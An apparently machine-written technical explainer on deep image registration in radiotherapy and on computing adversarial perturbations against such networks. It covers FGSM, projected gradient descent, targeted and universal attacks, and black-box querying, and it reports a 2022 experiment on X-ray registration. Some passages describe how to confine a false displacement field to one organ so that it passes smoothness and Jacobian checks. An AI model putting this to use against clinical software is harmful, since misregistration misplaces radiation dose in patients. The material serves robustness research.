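# Adversarial attacks on deep image registration networks in radiotherapy and medical imaging

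## What does image registration do in radiotherapy, and how do neural networks do it?

Image registration computes a spatial transformation that aligns two images, so that each point of the anatomy has the same coordinates in both. Software shifts, turns or bends one image, called the moving image, until it matches the reference, called the fixed image. Radiotherapy treats tumours with radiation, following a plan based on a scan that is often days or weeks old by the first treatment session. Registration relates that scan to the patient on the treatment couch.

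For decades, software registered images by repeated trial and adjustment on every new pair. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to do it in a single step. A registration network takes a fixed and a moving image and outputs the alignment, sometimes in under a second. However, networks that process images can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed by a small, deliberately computed amount (the adversarial perturbation) so that the network's output is badly wrong while the image looks the same to a person. *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* (Li, Furutani and Beltran, 2026) describes a case in which such a change took a network's output for a breast image from 95% "cancerous" to 99% "healthy". That network classified images, which is a related task to registration but a different one.

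### One patient, from planning scan to last session

Stereotactic body radiotherapy (SBRT) for a liver tumour gives a high dose in a few sessions and leaves little room for error in where the dose lands. The clinic starts with a planning CT, which supplies the tissue densities that software uses to calculate dose. The tumour may be easier to see on MRI, so the planner registers the MRI (the moving image) to the CT (the fixed image). The oncologist can then outline the tumour on one image and see the outline on the other.

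Rigid registration may be enough if the patient lay the same way in both scanners. It moves the whole image as one block, using only two shifts and one rotation angle in 2D, or three shifts and three rotation angles in 3D. In *A survey on deep learning in medical image registration*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the alignment of a patient's CT or MRI with a PET scan as a typical use. The assumption of rigidity holds well for the skull but less well for the liver.

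On each treatment day, staff must return the patient to the planned position. Many treatment machines can take a cone-beam CT (CBCT), a 3D X-ray scan of the patient on the couch. A CBCT takes around a minute, compared with several seconds for the planning CT, and suffers more from scattered radiation and motion. Clinics therefore use it mainly to verify alignment with the planning CT, according to *Inter-fraction deformable image registration using unsupervised deep learning for CBCT-guided abdominal radiotherapy* (Xie, Lei and colleagues, 2023). Rigid registration of the two scans gives the couch shifts needed to align the patient. Physicians usually prescribe matching either the bone or the target, and in the abdomen these can give different shifts because the liver moves relative to the spine.

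Other set-ups take two flat X-ray images at right angles instead of a CBCT. 2D/3D registration recovers the patient's position in space from these flat images. Software uses the planning CT to compute the X-ray images the machine would take of a patient in a given position (digitally reconstructed radiographs), and searches for the position whose computed images match the real ones. Each pixel combines all the tissue along one ray, so ribs, spine and tumour overlap in the image. Li and colleagues report that automatic 2D/3D registration often fails when the patient starts far from the planned position; therapists then bring the landmarks closer by hand before running the software.

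The liver also moves while the beam is on, because the patient breathes. A sensor on the chest can't reliably measure this internal motion. Li and colleagues cite a study that recorded instances of the diaphragm moving 38 mm while the chest wall moved 2.5 mm. Some machines therefore take X-ray video (fluoroscopy) during treatment. Hitachi's commercial system for proton therapy tracks implanted metal markers at up to 30 images a second and lets the beam run only while the marker is within a set distance of its planned position, typically 2 mm. However, the markers are implanted with a needle, and in the lung studies that Li and colleagues collect, this caused a collapsed lung in between 15% and 30% of patients. Markerless tracking would avoid the needle by locating the tumour, or anatomy near it, directly in each frame, but it has to do this within a fraction of a second.

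By the third session, the stomach may be fuller and the bowel may have shifted. Moving the whole image as a block can then no longer align the day's scan with the planning CT, so the clinic needs deformable registration, which lets each point move separately. It produces a displacement field, a list of vectors giving the movement of each voxel (the 3D counterpart of a pixel). Software can use this field to move the planning contours to the organs' current positions, so a physician doesn't have to redraw them.

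Software also uses the same displacement field to add up the dose from all sessions, since the anatomy is slightly different each time. To find the total dose to a given piece of bowel, it calculates each day's dose on that day's scan, uses the field to map that dose back to the planning CT, and sums the doses voxel by voxel. Errors in the field make the total wrong, because a wrong vector assigns one tissue's dose to another.

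### Conventional registration as a search

Conventional registration searches for the best alignment of each image pair. In the notation of Balakrishnan, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *VoxelMorph*, the paper behind one of the best-known registration networks, the problem is

$$\hat{\phi}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{sim}(f,\;m\circ\phi)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{smooth}(\phi)$$

Here $f$ is the fixed image, $m$ is the moving image, $\phi$ is a candidate transformation, and $m\circ\phi$ is the moving image warped by $\phi$. The solution $\hat{\phi}$ is the transformation that minimizes the expression.

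The term $\mathcal{L}_{sim}$ measures dissimilarity. The simplest choice is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared voxel-by-voxel differences between the two images. It works when the same tissue has the same brightness in both images, but not between CT and MRI, because bone is bright on CT and dark on MRI. Mutual information is suitable for such pairs because it measures how well brightness in one image predicts brightness in the other. Local cross-correlation is intermediate between the two. It compares the pattern of light and dark inside a small window (nine voxels wide in VoxelMorph) and disregards differences in overall brightness and contrast.

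The term $\mathcal{L}_{smooth}$ penalises fields in which neighbouring voxels move very differently. A common version sums the squared spatial gradients of the displacement over all voxels. Without such a penalty, software could match each bright voxel to any other bright voxel and produce a warped image that looks perfect but makes no anatomical sense. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. A large value makes the field stiff, so it may miss real changes, but if the value is small the field may follow noise. Chen and colleagues note that rigid registration often omits the penalty because the image already moves as a single block.

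The search starts from a guess, finds a direction in which the objective falls, takes a step and repeats. This is slow for a displacement field. The objective also has many local minima, so a poor starting point can lead to the wrong alignment, which is one reason therapists pre-align by hand. Li and colleagues argue that even the global minimum may not be the alignment the clinician wants. If ribs dominate the image, the best overall match may line up the ribs and leave the lung tumour misaligned.

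### Networks that output shifts and angles

For rigid registration, most networks predict the transformation parameters directly. The network takes the fixed and moving images as input, either stacked as two channels or through separate branches that merge later. An encoder condenses the pair into a list of features, using a series of layers that slide small filters over the images and gradually lower their resolution. The final layers convert these features into three parameters in 2D or six in 3D.

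To train such a network, developers need image pairs with a known alignment. An easy way to make them is to move a copy of an image by a random but recorded shift and rotation, then pair it with the original. The loss measures the gap between the shift and rotation the network predicts and the recorded ones, and training adjusts the network's weights to shrink that gap over many thousands of examples. Developers can also use alignments computed by conventional registration, but Chen and colleagues point out that the network may then never surpass the method it imitates.

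These networks depend heavily on the range of movements in their training data. According to Li and colleagues, a network trained on shifts of up to 10 pixels will often make large errors at 15. They state this as general experience and report no experiment. It follows that developers need $2^6 = 64$ times as many training examples to double the range of all six parameters in 3D. A conventional algorithm produces a similarity value that a physicist can inspect, but a plain regression network returns only six numbers for any input, with no sign of whether the images match after the move. An error in any of those numbers displaces the whole image.

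### Networks that output a displacement field

A rigid transformation uses six numbers to describe shift and rotation, which is too few to describe how a liver bends. Deformable registration uses a displacement field, which has three numbers for each voxel. For a volume of 160 × 192 × 224 voxels, the size that Balakrishnan and colleagues used, the field contains about 20 million numbers. VoxelMorph produces them with a neural network.

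1. Other software first aligns the two scans affinely, that is by shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing. VoxelMorph then takes the fixed and the moving image as one two-channel 3D input.
2. An encoder halves the resolution at each stage until the volume is one sixteenth of its original size along each axis. At that coarse scale a small filter spans a large part of the body, so the network can pick up large movements.
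3. A decoder brings the volume back to full resolution. Skip connections copy detail from the encoder straight to the matching decoder stage, which keeps organ boundaries sharp. This shape of network goes by the name U-Net. The output is a displacement $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{p})$ for every voxel $\mathbf{p}$.
4. A warping layer applies the field. For each voxel $\mathbf{p}$ of the fixed image it goes to the location $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{p})$ in the moving image and reads off the brightness there.
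5. During training, the loss compares the warped image with the fixed image, using the same two terms as the conventional objective.

The warping layer is what makes the scheme trainable. The location $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{p})$ usually falls between voxels, so the layer blends the eight nearest ones, each weighted by its closeness. In one dimension, if the displacement leads to position 10.3, the layer returns 0.7 times the brightness at position 10 plus 0.3 times the brightness at 11. Increase the displacement by 0.1 and the result changes by 0.1 times the difference between those two values. The output therefore has a derivative with respect to the displacement, and training can trace the mismatch between the images back through the warp to each weight of the network. (The same derivatives continue back to the input voxels, which is where an attacker with access to the weights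 starts.)

The network learns from the images themselves, so no one has to supply correct displacement fields. Chen and colleagues call this unsupervised training and describe it as the dominant approach for deformable registration. If the training scans have organ outlines, developers can add a loss term that rewards overlap between them.

Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the procedure as amortised optimisation. Conventional software minimises the objective separately for each patient, whereas VoxelMorph's developers minimise its average over a training set once and then fix the weights. The network then quickly approximates the result that the conventional search would have found for a new pair of images. If the approximation is not close enough, software can run the conventional search starting from the network's field, which is called instance optimisation.

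### Measuring whether an alignment is right

For real patients nobody knows the true displacement of every voxel, so researchers rely on partial measures. Target registration error is the distance between where a landmark lands after registration and where it should be:

$$\mathrm{TRE}=\lVert \mathbf{p}_{\text{registered}}-\mathbf{p}_{\text{true}}\rVert$$

Xie and colleagues measured target registration error for a network that registers one day's CBCT to another's in patients with liver or pancreatic cancer. Their landmarks were implanted markers and points picked by a physicist, such as the tip of a rib. The mean error was 1.91 mm, with a standard deviation of 1.18 mm. The average error was therefore about the distance between slices, which was 2 mm, but some landmarks were probably off by more than 3 mm. Target registration error can be measured only where someone can find a landmark,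 and much soft tissue has none.

Dice overlap compares outlines instead of points. If $A$ is an organ's region in the fixed image and $B$ the same organ's region in the warped moving image, then

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Dice overlap ranges from 0 for separate regions to 1 for identical ones. Two regions of 100 voxels each that share 75 score 0.75. A high score shows that the outlines agree, but it doesn't show whether the deformation field is correct inside them, because a registration can move tissue within an outline without changing the score.

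The Jacobian determinant is a check on the field itself. At each voxel, it gives the ratio of the tissue's local volume in the moving image to its volume in the fixed image. A value of 1 means the volumes are equal, and a value of 2 means the tissue fills twice as much volume in the moving image. A negative value means the field has folded, which living tissue does not do. For example, if the field sends voxel 10 to position 12 and voxel 11 to position 11 along one line, the two neighbours have swapped order and the slope between them is −1.

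Balakrishnan and colleagues used Dice and the Jacobian determinant to compare VoxelMorph with two conventional packages, ANTs and NiftyReg, on brain MRI. They trained VoxelMorph on 3,231 scans and tested on 250 others.

| Method | Mean Dice | Time on CPU | Time on GPU | Voxels with determinant of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine alignment only | 0.584 | – | – | 0% |
| ANTs (conventional) | 0.749 | 2 h 31 min | – | 0.14% |
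| NiftyReg (conventional) | 0.755 | 39 min | – | 0.60% |
| VoxelMorph, cross-correlation | 0.753 | 57 s | 0.45 s | 0.37% |
| VoxelMorph, mean squared error | 0.752 | 57 s | 0.45 s | 0.18% |

The network was faster than the conventional packages and about as accurate, and all the deformable methods folded a little tissue. On 39 further scans with outlines drawn by experts, VoxelMorph with cross-correlation scored 0.774, against 0.776 for both packages, and instance optimisation raised its score to 0.786. In a separate test of training-set size, that extra step took about 24 seconds per pair on a GPU. Brains keep their shape and show good contrast on MRI, which makes them much easier to register than an abdomen on CBCT, so the table is weaker evidence for using the method in radiotherapy than for the method itself.

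### What clinics use at present

Clearances and trials from 2025 and 2026 show plenty of AI in radiotherapy software, but very little of it is demonstrably in the registration step. Most of it draws contours. One example is AccuContour 4.0, from the Chinese company Manteia, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared on 23 January 2026. In the clearance summary, republished by Innolitics, Manteia describes the contouring algorithm as deep learning and the registration algorithm, both rigid and deformable, as "intensity based", which suggests conventional registration. The product also adds up dose across sessions, so a clinic may well call it AI software even though its dose accumulation uses a conventional displacement field.

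A Varian software package that the FDA cleared on 18 March 2026 divides the work similarly. It uses deep learning to contour CT and MRI images, and its registration is "manual and semi-automatic" (Innolitics, 2026).

The FDA (2026) cleared ART.1-US, from the Australian company SeeTreat, on 14 May 2026 for adults with head and neck cancer. The product is built around deformable registration, which maps the planning CT to the day's CBCT and carries the physician's contours across. The software calculates the delivered dose on the result. In the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *ART.1-US* (2026), SeeTreat states that the software does not use AI to draw contours, but does not say whether a network or a conventional search computes the displacement field. Its acceptance criterion for registration was a median target registration error below 3 mm. Up to half of the measured errors could exceed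 3 mm, by any amount, and still meet this criterion.

Markerless tracking has also reached patients. *Megavoltage intrafraction monitoring and position uncertainty in gimbaled markerless dynamic tumor tracking* (Serpa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a clinical reality for lung tumours on an accelerator that swivels its beam to follow the target. Brainlab's commercial ExacTrac Dynamic system guided breath-hold SBRT without markers in 24 lung patients, according to the abstract book of the European radiotherapy society, ESTRO (2026). Neither account attributes the tracking to a neural network. In particle therapy, which uses protons or heavier ions, Li and colleagues found no commercial fluoroscopy-guided system that used AI to locate soft-tissue tumours as of May 2026. The one clinical exception they know of is a carbon-ion system at Japan's National Institute of Radiological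 Sciences, which compares each X-ray frame with stored templates and adds some machine learning, but is not an end-to-end network.

Deep learning appears more openly in trials. The LEARN study, run by the University of Sydney's Image X group, will collect data from 300 patients to develop and validate markerless AI tracking. Under the protocol in DataLookout's *LEARN* entry, the method runs alongside treatment without intervening in it. A poster in ESTRO (2026) presents LEARN results under the heading of first-in-human AI markerless guidance for liver tumours. Another group in ESTRO (2026) used a network while treating 14 prostate patients between March and September 2025, but that network detects implanted gold markers in images taken with the treatment beam.

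Many of these tracking networks are not strictly registration networks. The Sydney thesis *A Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Cancer Targeting in Radiation Therapy*, for instance, tracks the prostate and the head of the pancreas by segmentation. Its network marks which pixels of a single X-ray image belong to the organ, without comparing a fixed image with a moving one. An attack on it would still misdirect the beam, but the results would be evidence about segmentation, a related task, rather than registration.

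In published work, learned deformable registration of treatment-day scans, the use closest to VoxelMorph, is still at the research stage. Xie and colleagues tested their network on existing scans from 41 abdominal patients. It took about five minutes to process one patient's set of CBCTs, which is fast enough to review a course of treatment between sessions but too slow to adjust the beam during one.

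## How is an adversarial perturbation against a registration network computed?

An attack on a registration network uses almost the same calculation as training. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the brightness of the pixels to increase it. The attacker limits these changes so that a person is unlikely to notice them. Researchers developed these methods on networks that classify images. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that the same framework fits other tasks if the attacker replaces the loss.

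### The attacker's problem

Let $g_\theta$ be a registration network with weights $\theta$, $f$ the fixed image and $m$ the moving image. The attacker looks for a pair of perturbations, $\delta_f$ and $\delta_m$, that solves

$$\max_{\delta_f,\,\delta_m}\;E\big(g_\theta(f+\delta_f,\;m+\delta_m)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_f\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\;\;\|\delta_m\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $E$ is the error of the predicted alignment, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. No pixel may become brighter or darker by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The altered images must also stay within the valid brightness range, here 0 to 1. CT measures brightness in Hounsfield units, with air at −1,000 and water at 0. If software maps a 2,000-unit range onto 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is 20 units.

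Some attacks instead limit the root-mean-square change over the whole image. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) use this limit in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*. Optical flow, the task of estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames, is related to registration and also outputs a displacement field. On a 256 × 256 image, a root-mean-square limit of 0.01 lets the attacker turn six black pixels white and leave the rest unchanged, which a per-pixel limit of 0.01 would not allow.

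An attacker could also make larger edits, such as adding or removing a whole structure. The 2020 paper *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* treats small bounded noise as the more likely attack, on the grounds that synthetic edits are hard to control and may need large training sets, whereas bounded noise is guaranteed to look realistic. That guarantee holds only if the budget is small. One of the best-known experiments on handwritten digits used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white.

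Brightness changes have a further advantage in registration because they leave the anatomy where it was, so the correct alignment stays the same. Chen, Bentley and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, gently bent the image as well as changing its brightness to attack a network that outlines abdominal organs on CT. If an attacker bends one of the two images in a registration problem, the correct alignment changes, and part of the network's new answer may be right.

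Unlike a classifier, which usually takes one image, a registration network takes two that an attacker could alter. An attacker who can alter only the moving image sets $\delta_f=0$. With access to both, the attacker can compute a separate pattern for each image or add one shared pattern to both. Schmalfuss and colleagues expected the shared pattern to be weaker because it has to satisfy more constraints. But it appears at the same place in both images, so a network could treat it as a structure that hasn't moved.

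### When is an alignment wrong enough?

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label. A registration network's output is continuous, so almost any perturbation moves it by some fraction of a millimetre, and the network has some error even without an attack. Deciding whether an attack on a registration network has succeeded therefore requires setting a tolerance.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks On a Regression Based Deep Registration Network*, attacked a network that directly predicts the parameters of a 2D rigid registration. They measured the passing rate, counting an X-ray registration as a pass if its error was within 2 mm. For a second network, trained on everyday photographs, they used a tolerance of 5 pixels. Attacks on organ outlines also need a threshold for success, and Chen, Bentley and colleagues chose a 30% relative fall in Dice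 overlap. For the liver, this meant a fall from 94.7% to below 66.3%.

A pass/fail result doesn't show how far the attack moved the network's output. Suppose the output is 1.5 mm too far left before the attack, and the perturbation moves it 3 mm to the right. It is now 1.5 mm too far right and still passes at a 2 mm tolerance. The distance from the true alignment is what matters for the patient, but Schmalfuss and colleagues measure robustness as the distance between the outputs with and without the attack. This measure keeps robustness separate from accuracy and works when the true motion is unknown.

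Rigid registration is slightly more complicated because its parameters, shifts and angles, have different units. A 1° rotation error moves tissue by about 1.7 mm at 100 mm from the axis, but hardly at all near the axis. To get a single number to maximise, an attacker can apply the predicted shifts and angles to a set of landmarks and use the average target registration error as $E$.

### Why tiny changes can add up to millimetres

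A linear estimator shows the mechanism in its simplest form. Suppose it reads an image of 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, multiplies each brightness $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, and adds the results to get a shift in millimetres:

$$\hat{s}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{65{,}536} w_i\,x_i$$

Every weight has a size of 0.005 mm per unit of intensity, some positive and some negative. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. One pixel can then move the answer by only 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 mm. But if the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, all the contributions have the same sign:

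$$65{,}536\times 0.005\times 0.01 = 3.28\ \text{mm}$$

A 2 mm error would require a perturbation budget of only about 0.006, or one and a half grey levels in an image with 256 levels.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed this linear explanation of adversarial examples. The change in output is the budget times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs, so it can grow with the image even though the largest change to any pixel stays the same. If the average weight size didn't shrink, an image of 512 × 512 pixels would give 13.1 mm, but an estimator fitted to finer images may well spread the same total weight over more pixels.

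Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01. The size of each change is the same as before, but most of the contributions cancel. The standard deviation of a sum of $n$ random signs is $\sqrt{n}$, so the answer typically moves by

$$\sqrt{65{,}536}\times 0.005\times 0.01 = 256\times 0.00005 \approx 0.013\ \text{mm}$$

The matched pattern shifts the network's output 256 times as far as one standard deviation of the shift from a random pattern. A tester could therefore try random noise for years without finding anything with a similar effect.

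Training with random noise gives little protection for the same reason. Developers often add noise to training images to make the network less sensitive to it. In the example, random changes of 0.01 raise the average squared error by about 0.00016 mm², which is too little for training to change the weights much, while the matched pattern raises it by at least 10.7 mm².

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this comparison on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images when trained without noise, 86.2% when trained with a random change of plus or minus the full budget at every pixel, and 90.4% when trained with uniformly distributed noise. Li, Cai and colleagues trained their registration networks with random Gaussian noise, and the attack still worked. Adversarial training uses the matched patterns instead of random noise.

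### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but it does have a gradient, which plays the same part near a given image. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

- $x$ is the input. For a registration network, it is the fixed and moving images together, or whichever of them the attacker can alter.
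- $y$ is the reference answer, such as the true shift and rotation.
- $L$ is the loss, for example the squared distance between the predicted and the reference alignment.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.
- $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps only the plus or minus of each number, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change.

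The method discards the size of the gradient because the budget applies to each pixel separately. Changing a pixel by its full allowance adds to the effect, even if only slightly, without reducing how much the other pixels can change. For a linear estimator, the resulting pattern is the worst possible within the budget. The calculation needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, much like a single training step.

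With a squared-error loss, the attack pushes the network's output in the direction of its existing error. If the predicted alignment is 0.2 mm too far left, the perturbation moves it further left. An attacker who doesn't know the true alignment may use the network's own unperturbed output as $y$. The loss and its gradient then start at zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The attacker can avoid this by first making a small random change to the images or by choosing a false alignment as the target.

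### Where the linear picture fails

A single step works best if the gradient at the original image stays the same across the whole perturbation budget. It does for the linear estimator by construction, but many deep networks consist of units that output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. Such a network is made of linear pieces, each with its own slope. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of these pieces, which tended to be more densely packed in that direction than in random ones. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image, although *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had called the linear explanation of adversarial examples "currently generally accepted".

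Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that, in image classifiers, larger perturbations bore less resemblance to the gradient at the starting image, and some successful ones even pointed against it. The arithmetic of the worked example therefore can't predict a deep registration network's error in millimetres. Doubling the perturbation budget may more than double the error or barely change it.

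A linear model whose weights respond to a real shift necessarily responds to a matched perturbation too. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network, by contrast, can represent a function that stays constant near each training image and still gives different answers for different images, although ordinary training doesn't require this.

Another explanation, which Dong and colleagues attribute to Ilyas and co-workers, is that images contain faint patterns that help a network predict the right answer in its training data, and the attack alters those patterns. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 review of particle therapy, cite evidence consistent with this explanation, again from classification. A network lost up to 28% of its accuracy on photographs smoothed with a filter, which suggests it had relied on superficial statistics of the images.

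Registration training could easily teach a network to rely on image noise. When developers make a training pair by moving a copy of an image, both images contain the same noise unless the developers add fresh noise to each. The network could do well in training by aligning this noise, without learning much anatomy. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why changes that mean nothing to a radiologist can change the network's output.

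### Projected gradient descent

The main lesson of the linear example still holds for deep networks: many small changes can add up if they push the same way. Since the best direction varies from place to place, the attacker takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

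$x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any pixel that has strayed outside the budget or the valid brightness range to the nearest allowed value. (The word "descent" comes from treating the attack as a descent on the negative of the loss.)

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.500, the budget is 0.01 and the step size is 0.002. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel reaches 0.510 after five steps. A sixth step would take it to 0.512, so the projection returns it to 0.510. If the sign flips after the third step, the brightness starts to fall from 0.506, whereas a single step of 0.01 would have taken it straight to 0.510.

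The result of the search depends on its starting point, so attackers often run it several times from random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The loss levelled off after a few steps and ended at similar values, although the perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. The experiments used classifiers, so this is only a reasonable guess for a registration network. Even for classifiers, the experiments did not rule out isolated perturbations that produce a much higher loss and that the search misses.

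A weak attack can make a network look safer than it is, and seemingly minor details affect an attack's strength. Schmalfuss and colleagues criticise a common version that sets the number of steps to the budget divided by the step size. This attack can never exceed the budget, but it may reach the limit only on its last step, leaving none to refine the perturbation there. Their own attack uses a more elaborate optimiser and adds a penalty for exceeding the budget. It can also replace clipping with a change of variables, which lets the optimiser search over unrestricted numbers and converts them into valid brightness values. In their tests of one optical flow network, the change of variables gave a stronger attack than clipping in every comparison that used a loss that worked.

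### Attacking a displacement field

For deformable registration, the output is a vector $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{p})$ at every voxel $\mathbf{p}$. The gradient with respect to the moving image follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_m L=\sum_{\mathbf{p}}\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}(\mathbf{p})}{\partial m}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{u}(\mathbf{p})}$$

The last factor is how much the loss changes when the vector at $\mathbf{p}$ changes. The factor in brackets is how much that vector responds to each voxel of the moving image. Software doesn't have to write out the full table of these responses, since it works backwards from the loss through the decoder, skip connections and encoder to the input voxels. Because the encoder combines information over large distances, voxels far from the liver can influence the vectors inside it.

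The moving image is usually both an input to the network and the image that the warping layer deforms, as in *An Unsupervised 3D Image Registration Network for Brain MRI Deformable Registration*. If the attacker's loss compares the warped image with the fixed image, the gradient reaches the moving image through both the network and the warping layer. Through the warping layer, the attack can raise the loss just by changing brightness, without misaligning anything. Computing the loss on the deformation field instead avoids this problem.

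Gradients can also pass through a search step inside the network. *CoRe*, a recent registration method, extracts features with a network and then compares many candidate displacements. Picking the single best candidate would cut off the gradient, because a small change in the features usually doesn't change which candidate is best. CoRe therefore takes a weighted average. If displacements of −2, 0 and 2 mm have weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the result is 0.2 mm, and it changes smoothly with the weights. CoRe does this to make training possible, but an attacker can use the same gradient.

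The simplest aim for an attack on a field is a large average error. With $N$ voxels, an unperturbed field $\mathbf{u}$ and a perturbed field $\mathbf{u}'$, the attacker maximises

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathbf{p}}\lVert \mathbf{u}'(\mathbf{p})-\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{p})\rVert$$

To attack one organ, the attacker restricts the sum to that organ's voxels. Chen, Bentley and colleagues did something similar in segmentation, with a loss that emphasised the organs of interest and gave the background no weight. An error confined to one organ could be hard to spot in an average over the whole volume. In a brain volume of the size used for VoxelMorph, about 6.9 million voxels, a 10 mm error throughout a 20,000-voxel structure raises the average error by only 0.03 mm.

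In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific false field $\mathbf{u}^{*}$ instead of accepting any large error, and minimises the distance between it and the network's output. The plus sign in front of the step therefore becomes a minus. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) used this form of the iterated sign method, with a budget of 0.02 and steps of 0.002, and steered optical flow networks towards the motion from a different street scene and towards a field in the shape of the number 42. Schmalfuss and colleagues used two simpler targets, the reverse of the original motion and zero motion.

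The loss has to suit the target. Earlier attacks on optical flow used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of vectors. A zero vector has no direction, and when Schmalfuss and colleagues tried this loss with the no-motion target, the perturbation did not change from its starting values. Someone who ran only that test could have concluded that the network was robust.

### Why a smooth field can still be wrong

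The no-motion target also shows why a smooth, fold-free field may be wrong. A field of zeros is perfectly smooth and its Jacobian determinant is 1 everywhere, but if the liver has moved 10 mm since the planning scan, the field misplaces every point in it by 10 mm. The smoothness penalty and the Jacobian determinant depend only on how each vector differs from its neighbours, so they don't measure this error.

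A local error can also pass a check of the Jacobian determinant. Suppose the attacker adds a false displacement along one axis that is 8 mm at the centre of an organ and falls off with distance as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 mm. If the true displacement is zero, the determinant stays between 0.76 and 1.24. The deformation doesn't fold, and local volumes change by no more than a quarter, which doesn't look unusual for soft tissue.

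Some registration networks can only produce smooth fields without tears or folds, but an attacker can still search among those fields for a wrong one. With an ordinary network, the attacker can add a smoothness term to the loss and accept a slightly smaller registration error in exchange for a more believable field. Comparing the warped image with the fixed image would expose many of these errors at organ edges. But inside an evenly bright organ, such as the liver on CT, a wrong vector may point to tissue that looks the same as the correct tissue.

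### What the attacker has to know

The methods so far are white-box attacks, which need access to the network's weights. They also tailor the perturbation to one image pair. A universal perturbation is a single pattern intended to work on many inputs. The attacker collects $K$ example pairs $x_k$ with reference answers $y_k$ and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta,\,x_k+\delta,\,y_k)$$

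An attacker can compute a universal pattern in advance and add it to a new scan without seeing that scan. For the linear estimator, the matched pattern is universal because the weights are the same for every image. In experiments by Schrodi and colleagues, however, universal patterns did little harm to deep motion networks at small perturbation budgets. The researchers concluded that the damage depends on how a perturbation combines with a particular image pair, which the linear model also fails to capture.

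In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the network's weights, but can train a substitute network and compute the perturbation on that. Mądry and colleagues describe an attacker who knows only the rough architecture and the training data. The perturbation may transfer to the real network because different networks often fail on the same adversarial image, but the error is usually smaller than with direct access. A black-box perturbation can be universal or aimed at one patient's images.

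The other option is to query the network by submitting altered images and recording its outputs. A registration network may reveal more per query than a classifier that returns only a label, because its output is a number that changes with the input. The attacker can change one pixel slightly, record the change in the predicted shift, and repeat. For the linear estimator, this takes about 65,536 queries, and changing a pixel by 0.01 changes the predicted shift by only 0.00005 mm. Software that rounds its shifts to 0.1 mm would hide that change, so the attacker would have to alter many pixels at once and estimate the slope from the combined effect.

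## What happened when registration and motion-estimation networks were attacked?

Researchers appear to have attacked a medical registration network directly in only one published experiment. Li and colleagues at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center presented it at the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's annual meeting in July 2022 and published it as an abstract. Most of the remaining evidence comes from optical flow networks, which estimate motion between two video frames.

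### The 2022 experiment on X-ray images

The network in this experiment uses a ResNet, a widely used image network, to extract features from the two images, and a second network to turn those features into the parameters of a 2D rigid registration. The researchers trained one version on 2,478 X-ray images from their own hospital and another on 22,471 everyday photographs from the public PASCAL VOC collection. During training, they randomly transformed the images, added Gaussian noise and used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. They then attacked both versions with the fast gradient sign method at increasing values of epsilon.

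The passing rate for X-rays, at a tolerance of 2 mm, fell from 97% to 20% as epsilon approached 0.1. The rate for photographs, at a tolerance of 5 pixels, fell more slowly, but the abstract gives no figures. In both sets the researchers found "abundant examples" in which a perturbation of a few per cent abruptly changed the alignment, even though the images looked unchanged to people.

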